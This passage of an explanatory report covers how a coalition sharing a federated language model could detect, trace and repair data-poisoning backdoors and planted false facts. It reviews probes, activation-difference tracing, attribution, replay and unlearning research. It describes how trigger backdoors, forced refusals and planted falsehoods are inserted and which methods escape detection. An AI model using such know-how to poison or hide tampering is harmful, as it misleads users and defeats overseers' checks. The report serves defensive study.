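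With the base model, the coalition can separate what joint training changed from what was already there. It could also make its own labelled examples by simulating the federation on public text, with and without known backdoors, and then train a detector on the merged results. This would avoid using a detector built for single adapters on averaged ones. PEFTGuard reached 97 per cent accuracy on a familiar type of backdoor with only 100 training examples. If each example took the 28 hours that the Sandia team needed for its 8-billion-weight model, 100 of them would take almost 17 weeks, so the coalition would probably need much shorter runs.

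If a scan of the final model turns up a suspicious phrase, the coalition can try the phrase on saved earlier versions to find out when it started to work. If it works on the final model but not on the one from round 50, the change came after round 50, and the next test can be at round 75. Seven such tests are enough to find the right round out of 100, provided that the phrase kept working once it started. A phrase that already worked on the base model is more likely to be a natural weakness or a problem with the supplier than the work of a member.

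The trigger phrase may not start working until long after the poisoning began, as happened in the network of sixteen where refusals spread. Measuring the probability of the bad answer would probably reveal the change earlier than waiting for the model to give it.

The stored updates may be the most valuable record. Merging dilutes a member's backdoor with everyone else's weights, but the coalition can recover the copy that the member trained by adding the member's update to the shared model from the start of that round. A scan for memorised text should be more likely to find the backdoor in this copy than in the merged model, although nobody appears to have tested that.

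Keeping the records takes a manageable amount of storage. At Carlson's figure of 130 gigabytes for a copy of a 70-billion-weight model, five members' weights from eight rounds take up 5.2 terabytes, and adapters need far less. Confidentiality is the greater obstacle, and a coalition that uses secure aggregation has no individual updates to store.

Comparing saved versions works only if the base model can be trusted, because a backdoor already in the base will be in every version and the comparison won't show it. In that case, the coalition has to inspect the base model as any other buyer would, without an earlier version to compare it with.

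## Can planted falsehoods be found in the finished weights?

A planted falsehood gives an investigator less to look for than a backdoor does. Trigger scanners look for a change in the model's behaviour. If one coalition member has changed the opening year of the fictional Varley Bridge from 1931 to 1913, the model gives 1913 to everyone who asks, so there is no such change to detect. The weights also store the false date in the same way as the correct ones.

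The search is easier in one respect, because a coalition can list facts to check. It could take a million entries from reference works, ask the model about ten a second and finish in 28 hours. But models also make mistakes that nobody planted. If this one gets one entry in twenty wrong, the test will produce 50,000 errors, and the date of the bridge will be one of them. The bridge may also be too obscure to appear in any reference work.

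Checking the training text instead is hardly realistic. *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* describes thorough screening by experts as impractical and prohibitively expensive, and coalition members wouldn't let one another's experts read most of the text.

### Comparing answers with a trusted source

Alber and colleagues, whose poisoned medical models passed the standard benchmarks, also built a program to check what such models write. As TechSpot describes it, the program picks out the medical terms in an answer and compares the phrases with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. For the bridge, the link would be

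Varley Bridge → opened in → 1931

and an answer that gave 1913 would conflict with it.

Artsi, Sorin and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, report that the program caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content (its recall) and that 81.3 per cent of what it flagged was harmful (its precision). They give its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, as 85.7 per cent, although the reported recall and precision would give 86.3 per cent. According to NYU Langone, the program works in nearly real time on consumer hardware and doesn't depend on which model wrote the text, so a headquarters could run it alongside almost any model.

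The precision would probably be much lower in daily use, because precision depends on how common false statements are. If half the passages in the test were harmful, the program must have flagged about 21 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, if only one statement in a thousand were false, 10,000 statements would produce about nine correct alarms and 2,100 false ones.

A more basic limit is the graph's coverage. Medicine has large databases of established relationships, but nobody keeps a comparable one for every bridge or military unit. If the program flags every claim that has no entry in the graph, it will flag most of what the members' private archives have added to the model, which was the reason for training together. If it lets those claims through, it will miss any falsehood on a subject that only the attacker has documented.

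The program also can't detect slant, because a slanted answer can agree with every link in the graph.

The second part of *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications* sensibly recommends checking a model's answers against knowledge bases as one safeguard among several, and warns against relying mainly on benchmark scores.

### How firmly the model holds a claim

Even without a reference work, a coalition could test whether a planted fact behaves differently from one the model learned normally. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Believe It or Not* by planting 24 false facts, one at a time, in a Llama model with 70 billion weights. They compared "belief depth", or how closely a planted fact behaves like genuine knowledge, across three planting methods: an instruction in the prompt, direct editing of the weights, and training on a large, varied collection of generated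 documents.

Some of their tests never mentioned the planted falsehood. After teaching the model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked it to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. A similar test for the Varley Bridge might ask the model to plan the bridge's fiftieth anniversary.

Models trained on the generated documents usually applied the falsehood in such tasks, while edited models mostly didn't. An edit often changed one aspect of a fact but not the others, which makes a crude edit fairly easy to expose. If the model gives 1913 as the opening year but plans the fiftieth anniversary for 1981, a tester can spot the contradiction without knowing the true opening year.

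Slocum and colleagues found that variety in the generated documents was a main reason these falsehoods carried over so well. They had to break long stories into single sentences for the editing method, which may have put that method at a disadvantage.

Challenging the model directly is less useful. The researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a passage, and had another model argue against the claim over four turns. Facts planted through documents mostly survived, except for some that contradicted basic knowledge. In a separate test on a 32-billion-weight Qwen model, longer reasoning made almost no difference. One answer described 350°F as the common advice but still ended with 450°F. Challenging the model about the Varley Bridge would therefore probably produce a confident defence of 1913.

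The researchers then trained a linear probe on the model's activations to distinguish true from false statements of general knowledge, and applied it to the planted facts. For most kinds of fact, the probe tended to classify the planted version as true and the original as false. An off-the-shelf truth detector could therefore give the coalition false reassurance.

Slocum and colleagues got better results with a stricter probe. They planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an 8-billion-weight Llama model, and also used 20 facts they hadn't planted. They trained the probe on 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each fact. The table shows which falsehoods planted through documents the probe could distinguish from genuine knowledge.

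| Kind of falsehood | Example | Did the strict probe detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's original training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Never |
| Conceivable earlier event | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to the LIV tour in 2022 | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
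| Obvious error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

A false date for an obscure bridge is most like the conceivable earlier events, because it contradicts a little training text but no basic knowledge. It is therefore uncertain whether the probe would find it.

The strict probe would also need labelled falsehoods. A coalition could plant some in a copy of its model, but an attacker's documents might leave different traces from the coalition's. The researchers found that a probe of this kind partly measured how "normal" a statement seemed, and the generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text. The probe may therefore partly recognise the documents' style instead of the falsehood. It could then flag an honest member that had trained on generated text with true content.

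### Comparing the model before and after an update

A coalition that has saved earlier versions of its model can look for what changed. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, each trained for a narrow purpose. Twenty had learned false facts. The researchers ran the old and new versions on 10,000 unrelated texts and computed

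*δ* = average of (*h*(new) − *h*(old))

where *h* is the list of activations in the middle layer at one of the first five tokens. One might expect almost no difference on unrelated text, but narrow training had shifted the activations there too. The researchers think this happened because all the training documents had a subject in common, so a constant shift towards that subject made every one of them easier to predict.

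They read *δ* in two main ways. The first was a technique called Patchscope, which converts *δ* into related words, including "culinary" for the cake-baking model. The second was to add a magnified *δ* to the activations while the model was writing, which made its output resemble the training text. For example, the cake-baking model produced a baking method when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

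An AI agent with these readings and five test prompts identified the general purpose of 91 per cent of the models. An agent without the readings did so for 39 per cent, even with 50 prompts. For a false fact, naming the topic counted as a success. A score of at least four out of five required more detail, and the agent with the readings reached it for only 30 per cent of the models.

For the Varley Bridge, the comparison might therefore point to bridges or engineering but not to the date. That would still help the coalition decide what to ask about.

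The trace became much weaker when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. With equal amounts of ordinary and false text, the agents could no longer reliably identify more than the topic. In one small model, even a little ordinary text removed the trace, but it also weakened the planted falsehood. The other models retained more of the falsehood. The broad training used to produce a chatbot left little or no trace, while training on a single professional field left a partial one.

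A coalition member's archive normally covers many subjects, so a few false pages about one bridge may leave no readable trace, even if the member doesn't try to hide them. Merging then adds the changes from everyone else's training. The method is more promising for checking a member's separate update, if the coalition can see it and the falsehood makes up much of what the member trained on.

A simpler approach is to ask every saved version the same questions and record the probability of each answer. The table shows invented figures for the Varley Bridge and, for comparison, the next bridge downstream.

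| Version | Varley Bridge, 1931 | Varley Bridge, 1913 | Next bridge, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.55 |
| After round 2 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.56 |
| After round 4 | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| After round 6 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.56 |
| After round 8 | 0.12 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The model's most likely answer is still 1931 after round 4, but the probabilities have been shifting since at least round 2. The figures for the next bridge hardly change, so a general loss of knowledge about bridges probably doesn't explain the shift.

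Such a record would let the coalition set aside most of its 50,000 wrong answers, because the starting model would already have given them. But it can't show which date is right, because the probabilities could change in the same way if an honest member's archive corrected a wrong date in the starting model. A falsehood already in the starting model, like a backdoor already there, would produce no change.

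### Secret questions from each member

Each member could also write questions on subjects it knows well, keep them private and ask them of every new version. A hostile member that knew the questions could make the model answer just those questions correctly. The members would have to run the tests on their own computers, since anyone hosting the model for them could read the questions.

How well this works depends on how many facts the questions cover. Suppose a subject contains 10,000 facts worth changing and a member has questions on 500 of them, chosen at random. The member then has a 5 per cent chance of covering any given planted falsehood. If the attacker changes 20 facts, the chance of covering at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A member can improve these odds by concentrating on facts that would do the most damage if they were wrong. For the Varley Bridge, the weight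 it can carry probably matters more than its opening year.

The tests should also include indirect questions, because a model can answer a direct question correctly and still lead to a wrong decision, as in Tian and Rizoiu's capital-city game.

If a secret question reveals an error, the member will have to show the question to the others, who may suspect that the member wrote it afterwards. The member can prevent this by publishing a hash of each question and answer before training begins. A hash is a short code computed from a text, and even a small change to the text produces a different code. The member should add a long random string to each text before hashing it, so that nobody can find the question by guessing. When the member reveals the question, answer and string, the others can recompute the hash and confirm that nothing has changed.

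Secret questions offer the least protection on subjects where falsehoods are easiest to plant. If only the hostile member has documents about the Varley Bridge, its allies will have no accurate record to base a question on. They may still have partial evidence, such as a photograph dated 1920 that shows a ferry at Varley and no bridge, which would rule out 1913 as the bridge's date.

### When identical weights give different answers

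Two members can ask identical weights the same question and get different answers, even when both set the model to always choose the most likely next token. Thinking Machines, an AI company, tested this setting on a Qwen model with 235 billion weights and published the results in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* in September 2025. It asked the model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times and got 80 distinct answers. All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave his birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight gave it as New York City.

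The differences came from rounding. Computers store a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two fours first, the sum is 1,000 + 8, which rounds to 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of its additions.

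The 80 answers therefore came from changes in the server's load, not from differences between machines. When Thinking Machines used calculation routines that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of these routines took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26.

*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or version of graphics processors can also significantly alter a model's responses. The problem is worst in models that reason at length, because a small early difference can lead to a different chain of reasoning.

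This matters for allies that buy their computers separately. The Eurasia Review opinion article *Allies Can Share The Same Military AI And Still Get Different Decisions* recommends recording each system's full configuration, including numerical precision and driver versions, and replaying the same inputs on different allies' hardware. The aim is to check whether the systems make safe decisions, but the same records would also help to distinguish tampering from rounding differences.

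For a short answer such as a date, rounding normally matters only when two answers are almost equally likely. If the model gives 1931 a probability of 0.401 and 1913 a probability of 0.399, rounding differences on a busy server might change the answer. Rounding would not explain a fall in probability from 0.62 to 0.12.

Before treating a different answer as suspicious, members should compare hashes of their weight files to confirm that they have the same model. To compare two versions, they should run both on the same machine, with the same software, precision and number of simultaneous requests. They should also run the unchanged version several times under normal load to measure how much its probabilities vary, and investigate only changes clearly larger than that variation.

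### When allies disagree about the facts

Even a large, well-measured change may reflect an honest disagreement. One member's records might date the Varley Bridge from its official opening, and another's from the day the first lorry crossed. Allies may also disagree about who started a border clash, with each government's archive supporting its own account. Training on either archive could shift the model's answers much as deliberate poisoning would, and members may disagree about whether the change is sabotage or a correction.

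The evidence that would settle the matter may also be classified. Suppose the model gives a bridge's load limit as 60 tonnes, but one member knows from a covert survey that the limit is lower. To prove this, the member would have to reveal the survey and perhaps how it managed to conduct it. It could tell the others only that the answer is wrong, but a hostile member could say the same about a correct answer. Publishing a hash of its view beforehand would show that the member already held that view, but not that the view was right.

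The strict probe that Slocum and colleagues used missed every planted falsehood about events after the model's original training. This is a particular problem because much of what intelligence reports cover is recent.

Members can still find some warning signs without agreeing on the truth. One is a difference between languages, since Churina and colleagues found that false beliefs carried over imperfectly from one language to another. Each sign can also have an innocent explanation:

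| Warning sign | How to look for it | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An answer changes and no member can produce a document that supports the new one | Compare saved versions | A side effect of training on another subject |
| Related answers contradict each other | Ask indirect questions | The model never learned the subject properly |
| The answer depends on the language of the question | Ask in each member's language | The members' archives disagree |
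| The change comes from one member's update | Test each member's weights separately | Only that member has documents on the subject |

An unexplained change is probably the most useful of these because the members can ask for the document behind the new answer without first agreeing on what the answer should be.

A government that plants a false date can also forge a register to support it. If the other members have no independent record of the Varley Bridge, they will have to decide whether the register is genuine without help from the model's weights. They also can't tell from the weights whether the government knew the date was false, because a government that believed the register could have trained the model on the same text.

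## What can a coalition do when it suspects tampering?

Suppose an analyst notices that the shared model refuses every question about one class of ship. The coalition should, in this order, stop using the model for that work, preserve the evidence, find the responsible update, repair the model and decide what to do about the member that sent it. Repairing the model too soon can destroy evidence, and a government that is accused too soon may refuse to let anyone inspect its files.

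### Stopping use and preserving evidence

If the model only answers questions, members can probably keep using it for unrelated tasks while they investigate. If it operates other software, they should stop using it altogether, because a wrong action may be impossible to undo. A hostile member could invent faults to keep the model out of use, so a second member should reproduce the reported fault before the coalition agrees to a long suspension. Members should also pause training, because further training by honest members can weaken a backdoor before anyone has examined it.

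The evidence includes the exact question and answer, a hash of the weights, the software settings, the stored models and updates, and each update's share in the average. Each member should keep its training files unchanged, because nobody else has a copy.

Every member needs its own copy of the shared records, since the host of the server may be the culprit. *When the Aggregator Cheats* describes an attack in which the server altered the model after the final merge, so no member's update was to blame. Members can check for this by averaging the stored updates themselves and comparing the result with the model the server released. A difference larger than rounding error would suggest that the server altered the model.

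In one image-classification test in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024), the tracing method made no mistakes with 50 or 150 saved rounds, but with only 10 it wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of honest members. A coalition that merges only eight times should therefore save every round. It should also practise restoring them, because Carlson reports that saving and converting model checkpoints were not yet stable at the American laboratories.

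### Finding the responsible update

The cheapest test is to repeat one merge without one member. If member *i* had share *pᵢ*, the result without it is

*w* + (sum of *pⱼ*Δⱼ over the other members) / (1 − *pᵢ*)

The coalition can repeat a merge without the suspected member's update, which needs no new training. If the model refuses to answer after the normal merge but answers after this one, the refusal depended on that member's update in that round. The test works less well when a fault builds up slowly, because the other members have trained on a shared model that already contained part of the fault, and their updates may preserve it.

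Jia and colleagues add up each member's influence over many rounds. Let *L* be the loss for the bad answer. A member's score is

*s* = −(sum over saved rounds of ∇*L* · Δ)

where ∇*L* is the gradient of that loss in the shared model and Δ is the member's update. A positive score means that the updates made the bad answer more likely.

An honest member can also score high if its records contain many legitimate refusals, because these make every refusal more likely, including the one under investigation. The method therefore computes a second score for the same answer to an unrelated input. An honest member of this kind should score high on both inputs, while an attacker should score high only on the one it targeted. The method groups members with similar scores and flags the groups whose second score is low relative to the first.

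The only text experiment used a small, older type of network to label tweets as positive or negative. The coalition had 100 members, 20 of them malicious. The method found all 20 under each of three kinds of attack, and wrongly flagged zero, two and three of the 80 honest members, respectively. Without the second score, it wrongly flagged eight to ten.

The method can fail badly when there is little attack to trace. It compares each suspicious group with the average of all the suspicious groups, so it always flags at least one if any exist. In an image test where the trigger almost never worked, it flagged ten of the 80 honest members and none of the 20 attackers. A coalition should therefore establish that the fault is more than an ordinary mistake before it looks for a culprit. Jia and colleagues propose adapting their scores for that purpose. Grouping members by their scores also makes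 little sense in a coalition of only five members.

*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023) traced a classifier's wrong predictions to a member with mislabelled data. On text, it identified the right member in 94 to 100 per cent of tests. The method handles a single label, not a generated answer. *ProToken* (Gill, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to language models.

ProToken relies on the fact that averaged weights are a weighted sum of the members' weights. For a given input, the output of a linear layer is therefore the same weighted sum of what each member's version of that layer would produce. The investigator runs the question through the shared model, substitutes each member's weights in some of the later layers, and computes

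score(*i*) = sum over tokens and layers of *hᵢ*·*g*

Here *hᵢ* is the layer's output with member *i*'s weights, and *g* measures how strongly each part of that output affects the token the model chose. The member with the highest total is the suspect.

In the main tests, six members trained four models with 270 million to 1 billion weights for ten rounds. Two members' training examples taught the models to refuse when a trigger appeared. ProToken picked one of those two members in 98.62 per cent of cases on average, compared with a third for random guessing. Individual measurements ranged from 40 to 100 per cent and were lowest in the first rounds, when the backdoor was still weak. With 55 members, 25 of whom held the trigger, accuracy was 92 per cent for one model and 95 per cent for another, compared with 45 per cent for guessing.

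These are the most relevant attribution results for a coalition, but they cover only one fixed refusal sentence in small models, not a planted false date or slant. ProToken also always identifies a suspect, even if the fault came from the starting model. It converts the scores into probabilities with a formula that exaggerates differences. If two members score 10 and 15, the second gets over 99 per cent, which is not the probability that this member is guilty.

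The method also compares the members' weights from a single round. If an attacker planted the backdoor in round 3 and behaved honestly afterwards, every member's copy in round 8 would have inherited it from the shared model, so the investigator would need to apply the method to the round in which the fault first appeared. With secure aggregation, the server wouldn't have the members' separate weights.

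The coalition can get stronger evidence by replaying the training without the suspect. It restores a version from before the fault, repeats the later rounds with the remaining members and tests whether the refusal reappears. It should also replay the training without a different member as a control. If the refusal disappears only when the suspect is missing, the suspect's contribution probably caused it. The Sandia team needed 28 hours for its 8-billion-weight model, so leaving out each of five members in turn would take 140 hours at that rate. Replays also may not reveal a single cause, because two members may each have contributed enough poison to cause the refusal, or all five may have trained on the same contaminated public source.

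### Did the state intend it?

Even a successful replay only shows that a member's updates caused the fault. Someone else may have poisoned the member's data, as in the experiments where honest members unknowingly trained on bad examples. Gill and colleagues mention accidental training on placeholder text and failures in the software that prepares data as other possible causes. The tracing studies can't distinguish these cases from deliberate attacks. Jia and colleagues, for example, count an honest participant as malicious if an attacker has taken over the participant's system.

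The coalition can learn more by asking the member to repeat its local training while an inspector watches. If training on the stored files reproduces the update, the poison was in the text, and investigators can ask where that text came from. If it doesn't, somebody may have changed the weights directly or trained on other files. Rounding and random choices during training also produce small differences, so the inspector needs several runs to know how closely an honest repetition should match.

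Neither result shows who was responsible. An intruder could have altered the weights, and a government could have placed the false documents in its own archive. Access logs, the documents' history and similar attempts in other rounds may help identify the source, though some of that evidence may be classified. A government that refuses an inspection isn't necessarily guilty, because its files may contain secrets it would protect anyway.

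### The cost of false alarms

In one *FedGraph* experiment, screening excluded 2.33 per cent of honest updates. Suppose a coalition has nine honest members and checks each of them in twenty rounds. The expected number of wrongly rejected updates is

9 × 20 × 0.0233 = 180 × 0.0233 ≈ 4.2

The rate comes from a single experiment with ten members, four of them malicious, so it may not hold for screening in general. With only one malicious member in ten, the rate in the same study was about 12 per cent, which would give nearly 22 wrongly rejected updates.

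Repeated rejections are often not proof of tampering. If the lower rate applies and errors occur independently, a rule that expels any member after two rejections would have about a 52 per cent chance of expelling at least one of the nine honest members within twenty rounds. Requiring three rejections would reduce that chance to about 9 per cent. In practice, errors probably wouldn't be independent, because screening would tend to reject the same unusual ally repeatedly, making that ally look like a persistent attacker.

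If the coalition wrongly rejects an update, the model loses one round of that member's training, which the coalition could restore later if it stored the update. A false accusation does more lasting damage, since the accused government may withdraw its data or retaliate by accusing someone else. A rejection should therefore lead to closer examination and carry no penalty by itself.

### Repairing the model

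The coalition can return to an earlier version, rerun the training without the suspect, train further on clean data, or try to remove the specific behaviour.

| Repair | What it needs | What the coalition may lose | How to check the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier version | A saved version from before the tampering | All training since then | Look for early signs of the fault, such as a rising probability of the bad answer |
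| Replay without the suspect | The suspect's identity and the other members' cooperation | The suspect's honest knowledge, and computing time | Compare with a replay that leaves out a different member |
| Further clean training | Correct text close to the affected subject | Some ability on other subjects | Test reworded triggers and related questions |
| Targeted unlearning | A precise description of the bad behaviour | Correct answers on related subjects | Ask questions that played no part in the unlearning |

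Returning to an earlier version is fastest, but Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) point out in *FedRecover* that the server may not know when the attack began. In the network of sixteen, for example, refusals became frequent long after the poisoning began. If the coalition can't date the attack, it has to return to the last version saved before the suspect joined.

A replay then recovers some of the lost work, but it has to do more than add up the honest members' stored updates without the suspect's. When Cao and colleagues tried that, the resulting models did little better than random guessing, because each stored update was a response to the poisoned model. Suppose an honest member's data always moves a weight halfway towards 1.0. When the poisoned model had the weight at 0.2, the member sent +0.40. If the weight is at 0.9 in the replay, the right update is +0.05, and adding the old +0.40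 would overshoot to 1.30.

FedRecover estimates the right update from the old one:

Δ(new) ≈ Δ(old) + *H*(*w*(new) − *w*(old))

Here *H* describes how the member's update changes as the weights change. In the example *H* is −0.5, so the estimate is 0.40 − 0.5 × 0.7, or 0.05. A real model has too many weights to calculate *H* exactly, so the method approximates it from earlier rounds. To stop errors accumulating, members compute real updates in the first 20 rounds, every tenth round after that, the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate looks abnormally large.

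In a test on images of handwritten digits, 40 of 100 members had planted a backdoor that always worked. FedRecover reduced its success rate to 1 per cent, as full retraining did, and saved the members an average of 88 per cent of the work. A coalition probably wouldn't save that work. The digit model trained for 2,000 short rounds, while the Sandia run had eight long ones, fewer than FedRecover's 20 opening rounds. Cao and colleagues also didn't test a language model. A coalition should expect to have to do a full replay.

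Replay also depends on finding every attacker. Jia and colleagues retrained an image classifier after their method missed two of 20 attackers. The attack's success rate fell from 17.4 to 5.6 per cent, and ordinary accuracy rose slightly, from 81.9 to 82.8 per cent. If the poison was in the starting model, a replay from that model will reproduce it.

The coalition can train the model further on clean data without knowing who was responsible for the tampering. However, this may not remove a backdoor designed to survive such training, or correct a falsehood on a subject that only the suspect has written about.

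Targeted unlearning is meant to make a particular answer from the model less likely without changing its other behaviour. For example, the coalition could train the model away from refusing questions about the ship class and towards its old answers on everything else. The coalition doesn't need the original poisoned files, but it needs to know what to remove. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) found in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* that existing methods did not remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning from image classifiers and language models, even with a fairly large computing budget. Unlearning is therefore best used as a temporary measure while a replay runs.

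Whatever repair the coalition chooses, the members should check it with questions the repair team hasn't seen. They also need to test whether the repair destroyed any knowledge, especially what the suspect contributed honestly.

### Deciding what to do about the member

The coalition can exclude a member's updates immediately as a safety measure, without deciding whether that member's government is guilty. It could continue training with the other four members and let the fifth return after an inspection. A member that was the victim of an intruder would then have a reason to cooperate. If every fault led to expulsion, the victim would have a strong reason to hide the break-in, and the others would lose their best source of information about the intruder.

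Expelling a government stops its future updates, but it keeps its copy of the model. If it planted a backdoor, it still knows the trigger. Its earlier contributions remain in the shared weights until the coalition replaces them. The remaining members should finish the repair before they deploy the model again, even if they are certain who caused the fault.

Before permanently excluding a member, a coalition could reasonably require a successful replay with a control, an independent repetition by another member and some evidence of intent. The accused member should be able to examine the evidence and run its own tests, but not vote on the result. These rules would sometimes leave a guilty member in the coalition, but the coalition could still keep that member's updates out of the average if the technical evidence against them was strong.

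### What to arrange beforehand

Members will find it much easier to agree on these rules before anyone is under suspicion. The Chandler project offers a partial model. According to Sandia Lab News, executives at the three laboratories signed a single memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights. The article says the memorandum made sharing possible but doesn't mention any procedure for tampering, exclusion or repair. The laboratories might settle such questions through their common superiors, but a coalition of states has no common superior, so its agreement should specify which versions to keep, which tests to run after each merge, who can suspend the model and who pays for a replay.

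Members should also digitally sign each update, along with its round number and a hash of the model they received. The signature prevents a server from altering an update and blaming the member that sent it. It doesn't show that the update is harmless, and an intruder who steals the signing key can sign poisoned weights.

In May 2025, the US National Security Agency and partner agencies at home and in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published guidance called *AI Data Security*. Its recommendations include using reliable sources, recording where data came from, checking files for changes and signing revisions. These measures would help a member keep outsiders from poisoning its archive and give it records to defend itself with after an incident. They offer the other members little protection against a government that signs its own false documents.

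A stronger arrangement would require each member to prove that it trained as declared. A zero-knowledge proof can show that a member ran the agreed calculation on files whose hash it had already published, without revealing the files. Producing these proofs still takes too long to be practical for large models. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) reports that proving one training step on 16 images took about 15 minutes for an image classifier with 10 million weights, though checking the proof took only a fraction of a second. If proving time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a single step for an 8-billion-weight model would take more than eight days to prove.

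Such a proof would rule out a direct edit to the weights, but it would not show whether the training text was true. A member that trained correctly on a forged register for the Varley Bridge would pass.

Lee and colleagues' main technical proposal is a wargame in which some language models design attacks and others design defences, while military experts review the results. Other models then monitor the deployed system, handle minor problems automatically and refer serious ones to experts. Lee and colleagues haven't tested the proposal, and because they treat the threat as prompt injection, the wargame could concentrate on misleading prompts and miss poisoned updates. They mention zero-knowledge proofs and blockchain audits only as subjects for future work.

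The exercise would be more useful if one team planted a known backdoor in a copy of the coalition's model and the others had to find it, trace it and repair the model. The results would show how long each step takes and how often members blame the wrong participant. The monitoring models should not be built from the shared weights, or they may contain the same falsehoods. They should also save the evidence before correcting anything, since an automatic fix to an apparently minor error could erase the first sign of an attack.

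Lee and colleagues suggest that experts set the security requirements, language models draft policies and look for gaps in them, and human reviewers revise the drafts before an "AI oversight committee" approves them. The drafting process seems sensible, although a model under suspicion shouldn't help write the rules for its own investigation. The proposal also doesn't say how the committee would decide a case against one of its own members.
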